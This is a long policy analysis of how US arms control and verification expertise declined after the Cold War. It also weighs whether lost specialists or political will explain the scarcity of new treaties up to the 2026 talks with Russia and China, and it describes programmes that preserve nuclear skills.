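Spending fell by two thirds when the second measuring campaign ended, then rose sixfold in two years. Around 1990, the Energy Department spent about $55 million a year on verification research other than the detection of nuclear tests. A dollar then bought about twice as much as in 2020. The categories may not match exactly, but the difference is large enough to show that the field shrank. The figures do not show how many engineers left in 2019 and 2020 or whether they came back.

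### Planning, handovers and retirement

The committee found that no organisation was responsible for verification as a whole, and that the government had no meaningful process for working out what it would need in ten to 20 years. The Office of Technology Assessment had made much the same complaint about inspection research around 1990, so poor long-term planning was already a weakness before the post-Cold War losses.

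One part of the planning did deteriorate. A group of agencies publishes a plan for nuclear defence research, including verification. The 2012 edition covered the period to 2017, but the next did not appear until December 2019. The 2008 and 2012 editions set timetables and measures of success and listed current funding for each subject. The National Academies describe the 2019 edition as closer to a statement of policy than a plan.

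DTRA's inspectors also had no formal way to tell NNSA's developers what equipment they needed, so they relied on colleagues they knew. DTRA's research branch once helped turn laboratory prototypes into working equipment, but from about 2016 it concentrated on helping military commands counter weapons of mass destruction, and no other office clearly took over that work. The IAEA is better served because one NNSA office has the job of developing instruments to the point where the IAEA can accept them.

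Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. Leaders at DTRA and in NNSA's research office told the committee the agencies understood one another's needs very well. The State Department said the list of verification needs it published each year had been largely ineffective in steering other agencies' research. The committee concluded that coordination worked to some extent but depended on personal relationships, which made it "fragile and transient". When an experienced official retires, the office may therefore lose its link to another agency as well as that person's knowledge.

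The committee cited NNSA's forecast that 40 per cent of its workforce would be eligible to retire by 2023, but that figure covers the whole agency, and not everyone who is eligible leaves. The evidence is firmer for the loss of one kind of practical knowledge. The United States shut its last plutonium production reactors in 1987 and its last American-owned uranium enrichment plant in 2013. People who worked in such places know what a secret plant might look like from outside, but most of their successors have worked only in laboratories. The closures caused this loss, which affects the detection of secret weapons programmes more than the inspection of declared missiles. NNSA warned of the danger while it was expanding a stewardship programme to deal with it, so it had an interest in stressing the problem.

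Recruitment was also difficult. Several subjects that verification depends on, such as radiochemistry, had fewer university programmes and graduates. Data scientists were plentiful, but private companies paid much more than the laboratories. In 2019, a new software engineer at Google could expect about $189,000, including shares and other benefits.

### Reviews from 2014 to 2023

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, had raised many of the same problems in its *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies* (2014). The Pentagon had asked it to assess technology for future treaties. The board explained, in a passage reproduced by the research blog beSpacific, that this would be "of limited value" without a wider look at the spread of nuclear weapons. It therefore studied how to detect secret programmes and smuggling networks as well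 as how to inspect declared weapons.

The Defense Science Board task force concluded that the existing tools, designed for the treaties then in force, would be inadequate for future monitoring, according to the National Academies' *Summary of the Defense Science Board Task Force Report*. It called for a single national strategy to unite the agencies, more use of commercial and public information, and earlier detection of countries seeking nuclear weapons, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defense Science Board* reports. It also urged NNSA to develop trustworthy information barriers with other countries.

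Seven years later, the 2021 committee could not tell how the government had acted on the board's central recommendation, to manage the problem as a whole. It credited NNSA with setting up places to test equipment and with its stewardship programme. The committee had worked remotely because of the pandemic, without classified briefings or visits to the laboratories, and it admitted that there might be a planning process it had been unable to assess.

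The committee was able to hold those briefings and visits before completing its final report, which it summarised in the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2023). Its assessment of planning hardly changed. It called the government's efforts to identify long-term needs "insufficient, incomplete, or unproven", and repeated word for word that warhead confirmation was not yet mature. It thought the research itself was impressive but too closed to outside ideas.

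The committee also noted that funding and attention had increased since 2021. Two of its former leaders had helped make that possible. Jill Hruby, its first chair, had left to run NNSA, and Corey Hinderstein, its vice-chair, had left to run NNSA's non-proliferation office, so both could act on the advice they had helped write.

The Energy Department paid for the study, and many of the committee's members had worked at its laboratories, so the committee's call for more research money is weaker evidence than its specific observations, such as the lack of a link between inspectors and developers. The Defense Science Board, which answered to a different department, had reached similar conclusions about planning and information barriers.

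The gains may not last. In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists reported funding cuts at the State Department, NNSA's non-proliferation office and the office that oversees American intelligence. It did not say how much of the money would have gone to verification.

### Judging compliance without visits

The State Department leads the groups of officials who decide whether Russia is keeping its agreements. After the inspections stopped, it continued to report to Congress that Russia had not gone above New START's limits on a large scale. It was less certain about 2024, judging that Russia had probably been close to the limit on deployed warheads for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number.

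In 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one fewer than the treaty allowed, so two more would have been a violation. Satellites could not show whether Russia had added them, so the officials had the same task as before with less evidence.

It is harder to tell whether the officials themselves had become less able. Losing ACDA's independent opinion in 1999 and a separate assistant secretary for verification in 2010 reduced the specialists' standing, but neither change proves that their judgements got worse.

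Claims about lost skill come mostly from former officials, including Norman Wulf, John Holum and people who had left the strategic stability office. They knew the offices well, and their accounts agree. But several were defending institutions they had worked for, and none compared the quality of compliance judgements before and after the departures.

One episode suggests that much of the ability to verify compliance survived. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, yet American officials later found that Russia had produced a banned cruise missile. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Intelligence agencies could still detect a forbidden missile, and government lawyers could still build a case from the evidence. But missiles are easier to detect than warheads because countries have to test them in flight.

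### Nuclear test detection improved

Detection of nuclear tests improved even though the United States never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The organisation preparing for the treaty had completed more than 300 monitoring stations by 2020, at a cost of about $1.2 billion, of which the United States had paid about a fifth.

Monitoring for nuclear tests relies mostly on seismometers. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake slides blocks of rock past each other, so the two produce different patterns of seismic waves. Other stations detect sound in the sea and the air, or sample the air for radioactive gases such as xenon, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

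By 2012 the network could detect explosions of less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, unless a country tried to muffle them. Analysts have since learned to find much weaker signals by comparing new recordings with those of earlier events at the same place. They have detected events as small as magnitude 1.7 around North Korea's test site. Between 2006 and 2017, seismologists detected and identified all six North Korean tests, one of which was probably below 1,000 tonnes.

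The size of an explosion still cannot be measured precisely at a site with no reference data, and estimates may be wrong by a factor of two. The 2021 committee also heard doubts about whether the Air Force's monitoring centre and the laboratories could keep enough experts, though it did not measure a decline.

This branch of verification probably did well because it had users who did not depend on the treaty's progress. The Air Force wanted the data anyway, and seismologists use many of the same methods to study earthquakes. The stations also gave analysts new recordings every day. Warhead confirmation had none of these advantages, since no inspector would use it until countries agreed on a new kind of treaty.

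### Chemical weapons experts and Syria

Chemical weapons specialists had steady work too. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, employed inspectors full time. The US Army was still destroying its Cold War stocks and did not finish until 2023. When the Syrian government agreed to give up its chemical weapons in 2013, there were people who already knew how to inspect and destroy them.

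The crisis began with a sarin attack near Damascus in August that killed hundreds of people. On 14 September, after three days of talks in Geneva, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors were in the country by the start of October, and within about a month they confirmed that Syria had disabled its declared production equipment.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. No country wanted to destroy the most dangerous ones on its own territory, so the United States did it at sea. Army engineers had already begun building a transportable plant that broke down the chemicals with hot water and other reagents, a method the Army had used on American stocks. Crews installed two of these plants on a cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*, and neutralised about 600 tonnes in the Mediterranean in the summer of 2014.

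Knowing how to destroy the chemicals did not help inspectors find any that Syria had hidden. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

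## What was lost in negotiation, and how much politics explains

Inspectors can check only the limits that governments have agreed to, and the United States has agreed to few new ones since the 1990s. Former ACDA officials link this to the loss of specialists. They argue that a government with few specialists prepares badly and its envoys lose arguments. Another explanation is that leaders who did not want treaties saw no reason to negotiate or to keep negotiators. If so, a larger staff would have produced few extra treaties. Four negotiations under three presidents with different goals help to weigh these explanations.

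### New START, 2009 to 2010

In May 2008 Norman Wulf told senators that former officials worried the State Department could no longer cope with nuclear proliferation. On 1 April 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed to negotiate a replacement for START, which would expire that December. They signed New START on 8 April 2010. Borger counts 21 months from the start of the talks to ratification. The original START talks had taken nine years.

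Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team, had studied Soviet and Russian nuclear policy since the 1980s. She ran the State Department's verification bureau, which had gained arms control offices in the merger of 2005. Edward Warner represented the Defense Secretary. The government could also call on people who had spent 15 years carrying out START. American inspectors had visited Russian missile bases throughout that time, and officials had exchanged data and argued over the treaty's wording with their Russian counterparts. Both sides were therefore adapting rules they already used.

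Holum thought that the State Department was losing its technical experts, but he wrote in 2013 that Obama had assembled "an exceptional team", and he put New START first among its achievements. The treaty is the best evidence that a depleted department could still negotiate when a president wanted it to. It is weaker evidence that the department could do so again, because New START's inspections stopped in 2020 and fewer people now have recent practice.

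The New START talks overran. The original START treaty lapsed four months before the presidents signed its successor, and inspections stopped for about 16 months, until April 2011. The hardest disputes were over missile defence and the sharing of flight-test data, and the presidents had to settle some of them personally. More specialists would probably not have saved much time on those disputes.

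Expertise may have mattered more to what the treaty covered. New START left out stored warheads and short-range weapons, and nobody had a tested way to count them. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary, now cites Russia's lead in short-range weapons as an "intolerable disadvantage" and a reason for wanting a different treaty. The Obama administration had chosen a narrow treaty partly because it wanted an agreement quickly, so unfinished verification research was at most one cause of the omission.

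### The India agreement, 2005 to 2008

In July 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civilian nuclear technology, although India had tested nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The State Department's non-proliferation specialists objected. In Holum's account, they argued that the United States would seem to be using the treaty against its adversaries while excusing its friends, and would find the treaty harder to enforce. The department wanted closer relations with India and overruled them.

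Holum thinks the president would almost certainly have approved the agreement even if the specialists had taken their case to him. The 2008 votes in Congress support this view, as the House approved the agreement by 298 to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13. But Holum can imagine better terms, such as an Indian commitment to give up nuclear weapons eventually, which the United States had itself accepted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India already favoured worldwide disarmament in principle, so it might have agreed to a vague pledge, though such a pledge would have been worth little.

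Wulf drew a different lesson in testimony published by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. He said a government that decides case by case will almost always weaken its general principles. The United States gave up a principle for India's sake, while India kept its weapons programme.

The government had the experts it needed in this case, and they made their argument. Hiring more would not have helped, because they had no way to take that argument past the Secretary of State, although the 1999 merger was supposed to give their under secretary one.

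### The Iran agreement, 2013 to 2015

The nuclear agreement with Iran took 20 months to negotiate, by Borger's count. It depended on calculation to an unusual degree. American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, instead of the two or three months that they estimated in 2013. Specialists call this the breakout time. In simplified form it is

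T = W / (n × s)

where W is the enrichment work needed for one bomb's worth of uranium, n is the number of centrifuges (the machines that do the work) and s is the work that each machine does in a year. Halving the number of centrifuges doubles the time. But W is much smaller if a country starts from uranium that it has already partly enriched, so a limit on machines alone would have left a large loophole. Iran agreed to enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent. It also accepted limits on research into better machines, which would have raised s.

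Whenever Iran proposed a change to one of these numbers, somebody had to work out how it would affect the others. The Energy Department's laboratories, including the weapons laboratories, did much of this work. They also helped to redesign a reactor at Arak so that it would produce far less plutonium. In February 2015 the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist from MIT, joined the talks. He dealt directly with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, who had a doctorate from MIT.

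Wulf's task force had thought it unacceptable for the State Department to rely on other departments for all its technical knowledge. The Iran talks suggest that borrowing experts can work well when a cabinet member understands the subject and the president wants an agreement. The laboratories could lend people because the nuclear weapons programme, which did not depend on diplomacy, paid for most of their staff. None of this protected the agreement, which President Trump left in May 2018 while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

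### North Korea, 2018 to 2019

President Trump did want an agreement with North Korea. On 8 March 2018 he accepted an invitation to meet its leader, Kim Jong Un. Joseph Yun, the State Department's special representative for North Korea, had retired a few days earlier, and the post stayed empty until August. The United States therefore prepared for its first summit with North Korea, held in Singapore in June, without a special representative.

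The department found a substitute in Sung Kim, the ambassador to the Philippines, who had handled earlier talks with North Korea and came back to negotiate the text. The statement the leaders signed committed North Korea to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". It did not define denuclearization, which the two governments had long understood differently, and it included no timetable or inspections.

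Stephen Biegun, a car company executive with long experience in foreign policy, took the vacant post in August. He led a team to Pyongyang three weeks before the second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019. That summit ended without an agreement. Kim Jong Un offered to close facilities at Yongbyon, his main nuclear complex, in return for relief from the most damaging sanctions, but Trump wanted more. American officials said later that the North Korean negotiators had lacked the authority to discuss nuclear weapons before the leaders met.

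These talks come closest to showing a willing president held back by a shortage of staff. If specialists had spent the spring of 2018 on a definition, the leaders might have learned in June how far apart they were, but they would still have been far apart. By Hanoi the Americans had a working team, and the summit still failed because the two sides could not agree on what each would give up.

### Did leaders cause both shortages?

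The strongest testimony for the political explanation comes from people who regretted the loss of experts. Andrew Semmel, who helped to run the 2005 merger and thought it had achieved little, told senators in 2008 that any arms control organisation "will only work if the senior leadership want it to work". Without that support, he said, its officials might be included in discussions and still not be heard. He was "somewhat agnostic" about bringing back an independent agency, and warned that a new president might not be able to reorganise the government and start new negotiations at the same time.

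Pranay Vaddi made a similar point in 2019, after most of his former colleagues had left the strategic stability office. He thought the State Department was no longer equipped to negotiate, but he told Borger that the lack of political appointees with a White House mandate was an even greater handicap. Talks between experts, he said, are "only as valuable as the political empowerment that is given to them". Events that year support his view. According to Borger's sources, the NSC tried to stop a January meeting in Geneva between Andrea Thompson, the under secretary for arms control, and Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, but it went ahead briefly. They met again in Prague in June for two hours, plus a half-hour lunch, and set no date for another meeting.

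John Bolton, then the national security adviser, denied that time was short. "If you really want to negotiate, you can do it fast," he said, describing himself as an old arms control negotiator. He had led the American side in negotiating the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which took about six months, but that treaty had no inspections of its own and relied on START's. A government can negotiate quickly if it leaves verification out or if an earlier treaty already supplies it. With New START gone, neither Bolton's method nor Gottemoeller's could now rely on an existing treaty.

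Trump's decision to leave the INF Treaty came before most of the departures from the strategic stability office, which also favours the political explanation.

Russian and Chinese leaders were reluctant too. In March 2020 Trump appointed an envoy, Marshall Billingslea, to seek a new agreement with Russia and China. He invited China to talks that June, although its foreign ministry had said it had "no intention" of joining, according to the South China Morning Post's *China invited to nuclear talks with Russia and US*. Russia sent Ryabkov to meet Billingslea repeatedly. But Moscow found it hard to accept the principle of a cap on the whole American and Russian arsenals, according to a speech from that year on the New Paradigms Forum, the website of Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official. In October Russia offered to freeze its warheads for a year. The Americans wanted to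 verify the freeze, the Russians wanted no further conditions, and they had not reached agreement when Trump lost the election.

Poor preparation may have hurt the United States here, since it was asking to verify a limit on stored warheads without a finished method for doing so. But Russia was resisting any verification, so a finished method would have helped only if it had persuaded Russia to accept verification.

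Within two weeks of taking office in January 2021, Joe Biden extended New START for five years, which required a decision but very little drafting. His administration then opened a strategic stability dialogue with Russia, hoping to limit new kinds of long-range missile and address all nuclear warheads, the Arms Control Association reported that autumn. The two countries met three times before Russia invaded Ukraine and Washington broke off the talks. In 2023 Biden offered to resume arms control talks separately from the war, but by November Russia had not replied, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel. China held one meeting with American officials that month and did not agree to another because it objected to American arms sales to Taiwan.

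During those years the United States wanted talks and found people to hold them, and the talks stopped for reasons unrelated to staffing. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, give a reason that doesn't depend on any one leader. They write that China may have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and that treaties between the United States and Russia alone no longer fit a world with three large arsenals. On this view, the old agreements would have been in trouble even if ACDA had survived intact.

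Ford also criticized the experts themselves. In the New Paradigms Forum's *The Politics of Arms Control*, he argued that parts of the arms control community had developed their approach in the friendlier years after the Cold War, and that it had become "profoundly maladaptive" once the great powers were rivals again. He also thought that Western governments had let their habits of strategic planning decline badly. Ford served a president whom most arms control experts opposed, but his complaint raises the possibility that an office could be full of people who are good at the wrong task, which a count of staff would not show.

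### What would tell the two apart

A missing treaty is weak evidence, because both explanations predict it. They differ over what happens once leaders do want an agreement.

| What to look for | If leaders are the obstacle | If staff are the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders agree to negotiate | Talks open quickly, with people borrowed from elsewhere | Talks open late, or nobody in the delegation knows the last treaty |
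| The first American proposal | Clear, but with little on offer | Keeps changing, or lacks definitions and verification terms |
| An offer from the other side | Leaders refuse or ignore it | Officials cannot assess it before it lapses |
| A new president, the same staff | Talks start or stop at once | Little changes until the office has refilled |

Most of the evidence favors politics as the explanation. New START, its 2021 extension and the Iran talks all moved fast once a president wanted them to. The clearest evidence that lost expertise was to blame would be a government that wanted talks but could not staff them. The nearest example, in the spring of 2018, lasted a few months.

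But the comparison treats leaders' wishes as fixed, when experts can influence them. In the 1960s ACDA's specialists kept the Non-Proliferation Treaty available as an option until President Johnson chose it. Wulf also told the senators that governments match the rank of a visiting official, and that office directors were by then holding talks abroad that Senate-confirmed officials had once held. A junior American official therefore meets a junior counterpart, who is less likely to bring an offer that would interest a president.

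There is also a reason why a shortage can look harmless for a long time. Suppose that the American and Russian governments are each ready to negotiate in one year out of three, independently of each other. Both are ready in

1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

of all years, or two years in 18. Suppose further that a well-prepared government turns 80 per cent of these chances into a treaty and a depleted one 40 per cent. Over 18 years the first can expect 1.6 treaties and the second 0.8. In the other 16 years nobody could tell the two governments apart, and a budget official who looked at any one of them would see specialists with nothing to show. The numbers are invented, and governments' moods are not really independent. The lesson holds for any numbers as long as good opportunities are rare.

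### Preparing before anyone asks

Ian Fleming Zhou's December 2026 feature in *Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's magazine, is about the vanishing infrastructure of arms control. It lists "pre-negotiation capacity" first among the things the association says governments need and the United States has lost. The term is useful because it names work done before there is a delegation to staff.

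Arms control requires people to decide which limits would serve the country and what it could give up in return, define what will be limited, test ways of checking it, and find out informally what the other side might accept. Most of this work takes longer than the talks. Sandia started on its system for monitoring a missile plant four years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, and the most ambitious ways of confirming that an object is a warhead may still be years away.

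A presidential term lasts 48 months. If a treaty takes 21 months from first meeting to ratification, as New START did, a president who needs two years of preparation first has three months to spare. One who needs three years cannot finish in a single term. New START's negotiators could skip much of the preparation because they were building on START. The next negotiators will have to do more, particularly if the treaty is to cover stored warheads or include China.

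Shortages of expertise at this stage are easy to mistake for a lack of political will. A president without a detailed proposal may announce an ambitious goal and lose interest when told it will take years, and to outsiders he would seem never to have been serious.

Some of the preparation has moved outside the State Department. From 7 to 11 July 2025, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and a Harvard research project held a meeting on nuclear risk between the United States and China. The State Department carried out its layoffs on the last day of that meeting. The Academy's *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) recommends "Track II" dialogues, in which academics and former officials explore ideas that governments cannot yet discuss. In May 2026, the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory held a workshop on diplomacy among Washington, Moscow and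 Beijing. CGSR (2026) lists among the workshop's questions what the three should want to talk about. Such meetings keep people thinking and can pass ideas to a government, but they cannot settle what a government is willing to trade.

### The talks of 2026

Trump's statements in 2026 offered a chance to test the two explanations, because he called for a new treaty seven months after the layoffs. On 5 February, the day New START expired, he wrote that "our nuclear experts" should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The government's aims then shifted from one speaker to the next:

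- On 7 January Trump had told *The New York Times* that China ought to take part but that he would make a deal with Russia alone.
- On 6 February DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that a new agreement must cover all Russian nuclear weapons and deal with China's growing arsenal.
- On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary for arms control and nonproliferation, spoke of multilateral talks, which might also take up nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

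DiNanno did not explain where such talks would take place or what each side would gain from them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The association was harsher in *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), where it said Trump had been talking about "denuclearization" since 2019 without a coherent plan. It is an advocacy group and opposes much of his nuclear policy, but the three statements do describe three different negotiations. One would expect that inconsistency if the government had skipped its preparation or if the president had not made up his mind.

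The US response to a Russian offer is easier to interpret. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to New START's central limits for another year without a formal agreement. Trump called it a good idea, but according to Russia he had not formally replied by 4 February 2026. The offer was simple enough for a handful of officials to assess. Gottemoeller, by then out of government, told senators on 3 February that accepting it could spare the United States from facing a rapid Russian build-up at the same time as China's. Expert advice was available, and the decision lay with the White House. When reporters asked Yeaw two weeks later about rumours of an informal understanding, he said it was "still in the President's hands".

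An American delegation also managed to meet Russian officials in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet Chinese officials the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026). The talks concerned a possible multilateral treaty, according to a Reuters report summarised in European Pravda's *Reuters* (2026). China's ambassador had already said that his country would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", and wanted the two larger nuclear powers to cut their arsenals first.

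Contacts continued through the autumn. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials had been quietly discussing China's arsenal and an American charge that China tested a nuclear device in June 2020. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in the week of 5 October. In May the United States, Britain and France had proposed talks among the five on better monitoring of nuclear tests. But on 8 October Yeaw gave a public presentation at the United Nations that several diplomats called "confrontational". He repeated the charge against China and argued that nobody could verify compliance with the test ban treaty's strict standard. Yeaw was carrying out policy, and a larger staff would not have made that policy more conciliatory.

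On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. The day before, in *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works on reducing nuclear risks, had advised modest expectations. It would consider the meeting a significant success if the leaders clearly directed diplomatic, political and military experts to begin sustained talks.

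The leaders announced "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps towards limits on arsenals. It also mentions no agreement on artificial intelligence, although the three governments had reportedly been discussing a commitment to restrict its use in nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports that Ryabkov said the next day that the conditions for official disarmament talks did not yet exist, either between Russia and the United States or among all three countries.

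Two details from Shenzhen suggest that there was something for experts to work on. Xi did not repeat China's usual refusal to negotiate until the others had made deep cuts. Trump also told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building more, which he called "a hard thing". If he reported the exchange accurately, a serious answer would require working out which weapons count towards the 2,000, how American inspectors would confirm that China had stopped, and what Russia would do meanwhile. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), urged the three leaders to give their senior diplomats and experts this kind of task. He also noted that the five recognised nuclear powers had been holding a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

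So far, 2026 mostly supports the political explanation. Nobody has described a nuclear meeting that the United States had to cancel or cut short because it lacked specialists. The strongest complaint about staff concerns the Iran crisis. *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say US is paying the price* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that former officials argued in July that the State Department layoffs were hurting the United States in that crisis. A bill in Congress would let dismissed Foreign Service officers return without retaking the entrance examination, but it would do little for arms control, where most long-serving specialists were civil servants.

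The dialogue announced in Shenzhen could be a better test. If the three governments set a date and Washington sends a delegation with a prepared position, a shortage of staff was not the obstacle. If Moscow and Beijing attend and the Americans ask for more time to decide what they want, that will be the first clear case supporting Zhou's argument.

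## Programmes that kept or rebuilt scarce nuclear skills

Nuclear weapons designers also lost their main activity after the Cold War. The United States had stopped producing new warheads by the time it stopped nuclear testing in September 1992. Congress gave the weapons laboratories a permanent programme to keep their skills in use, but never did the same for treaty specialists. Governments, foundations and international organisations have tried other ways of keeping nuclear skills, most of them much cheaper.

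| Programme | Who pays | For how long | What participants do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile stewardship | Congress, through the Energy Department | No end date | Look after existing warheads without testing them |
| Nonproliferation Stewardship Program | Congress, through the Energy Department | Since 2020, no end date | Practise the steps in making a bomb, so as to recognise them abroad |
| University consortia | The Energy Department | Five-year grants, renewable | Take degrees and do research, partly at a national laboratory |
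| Placement fellowships | Foundations, scientific societies or the host agency | Usually six months to two years | Work in a government office, legislature or think tank |
| Chemical weapons inspectorate | Member states | At most seven years per person | Inspect chemical plants and the destruction of weapons |
| United Nations roster for Iraq | Iraqi oil revenue | 2000 to 2007 | Train, go home and wait for a call |

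### Weapons design without tests

Until 1992, weapons designers checked their calculations by exploding devices under the Nevada desert. Since then they have relied on computer simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and studies of how plutonium and other materials age. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two design laboratories, also check each other's judgements, whereas each used to validate its own warheads by testing them. Officials call this work stockpile stewardship. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999) pointed out that expert judgement had always mattered, because tests of complete weapons were rare. The United States has launched a ballistic missile and detonated its nuclear warhead only once, in 1962.

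The stewardship plan called for about $4.5 billion a year for ten years, more than 70 times ACDA's budget in 1995. It was also part of a political bargain. In August 1995, President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear tests, and in the same statement he called a safe and reliable arsenal a supreme national interest. The funding reassured people who feared that warheads would decay unnoticed. The Senate still rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999, but Congress kept funding stewardship.

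Congress still worried that the laboratories were losing the people they needed, so in 1996 it ordered a study. The commission that carried it out is usually called the Chiles Commission, after its chairman, the retired admiral Henry Chiles. Its members talked with more than 1,000 weapons workers in groups and at least 100 in private. They also surveyed 10,700 people, of whom 5,733 replied. The commission reported on 1 March 1999, a month before ACDA closed.

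The commission found that the eight weapons sites had cut their workforce by about 23 per cent since 1993, mostly by hiring few people and paying older ones to retire early. Between 1993 and 1996 the weapons divisions at Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which makes uranium parts, hired 60 people and lost over 1,200. By the late 1990s more than 34 per cent of the weapons workforce was over 50, compared with about 20 per cent of all American scientists and engineers.

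The designers were older still. More than 60 per cent of those at the two laboratories were between 50 and 65, and a new designer needed at least five years of work alongside experienced ones. If the older group's ages were spread evenly across that range and everyone retired at 65, a third of the group, or a fifth of all the designers, would have left before a recruit hired at the time finished training.

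Funding had steadied by the time of the study, and the commission said that the programme was "not in crisis". But workers told its members that they doubted the government's long-term commitment, expected more sites to close and feared for their own jobs. The commission thought these doubts gave weapons work the image of a "sunset industry". Because of the pause in hiring, engineering students at universities where the laboratories had once recruited heavily no longer knew much about them. New recruits often spent long periods on unclassified work, sometimes unrelated to the job they had been hired for, while they waited for security clearance.

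The commission advised the Energy Department to plan its hiring years ahead and to let the contractors who run the sites offer competitive pay. It asked Congress to commit money for several years at a time. It also proposed keeping a small reserve of former weapons workers to call back in an emergency and having retired staff help train their successors.

Later reviewers disagreed about how well the workforce recovered:

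- A panel on the nuclear stockpile led by John Foster (2001), which reported to the Senate, still found "deep morale and personnel problems".
- In GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), auditors judged the contractors' ways of recruiting and keeping critical staff generally effective.
- The Pentagon then asked Chiles to lead a second study, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Preserving a Nuclear Workforce* reports. His new task force found fault with every body in the nuclear enterprise and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, suggested exchanges of staff between agencies to keep the remaining talent in the field.

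Of these reviews, GAO's looked at the contractors, while the second Chiles study also covered the Air Force, the military commands and Congress. Scheber and Harvey add a narrower complaint, that over two decades reviewers had repeatedly found the country unready to design new warheads. Together, these findings suggest that stewardship preserved the skills people used every day. Staff continually examined and repaired old warheads but had few chances to design a new one.

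Demand for weapons expertise eventually returned. In 2010 President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the weapons complex while he was seeking Senate votes for New START, so an arms control treaty helped to fund weapons expertise. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports that NNSA, which runs both the weapons complex and verification research, requested $27.44 billion for weapons for the 2027 fiscal year. That is about three times the 1999 plan after inflation. Williams (2026), who heads NNSA, told a House committee that it would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* reports that NNSA has also set up a programme to speed up warhead design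 and requested $499 million for it. NNSA could expand because it still had experienced staff to teach new recruits.

Arms control could not copy this design directly. The country has thousands of warheads that need looking after whatever happens in diplomacy, and senators from states with a laboratory or plant defend its budget. Treaty specialists have no comparable daily work once talks stop.

Some of the stewardship money helps arms control indirectly. The Department of Energy uses weapons scientists to assess foreign weapons programmes and possible terrorist devices (Department of Energy, 2025). But the weapons side has the stronger claim on shared staff and buildings, since NNSA asked for only $2.39 billion for non-proliferation and counterterrorism in 2027. It also plans to move a plutonium operation at Los Alamos that year from its non-proliferation office to the office that makes new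 weapon cores, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The operation had been taking apart old cores for disposal.

### A smaller stewardship programme for detection

NNSA started the Nonproliferation Stewardship Program in 2020 because the people who had worked in American enrichment plants and plutonium reactors were retiring. The National Academies likened the need for it to the need for stockpile stewardship. In both cases the country had stopped an activity that taught people things they could not learn from documents.

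Participants relearn by doing the work on a small scale at test sites and laboratories, where they run enrichment equipment, convert uranium from one chemical form to another, make uranium parts and process plutonium. This experience helps them judge what a hidden plant would release, what its operators would buy and how it would look from above. One project records how uranium conversion works and passes that knowledge on to younger staff "before the permanent loss of critical expertise", in the department's words. A leadership scheme for early-career scientists is due to take in its fourth group in 2027. It combines research with management training and lessons in non-proliferation, according to Berkeley Lab.

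The programme grew from $22.5 million in 2020 to $162 million in 2026. The table also shows the department's separate budget for monitoring and verification, which pays for work on future arms control agreements and for help to the IAEA.

| Fiscal year | Nonproliferation Stewardship Program ($ million) | Monitoring and verification ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 124.9 | 118.1 |
| 2026 | 162.0 | 102.8 |
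| 2027, requested | 174.4 | 104.0 |
| 2031, planned | 188.8 | 115.2 |

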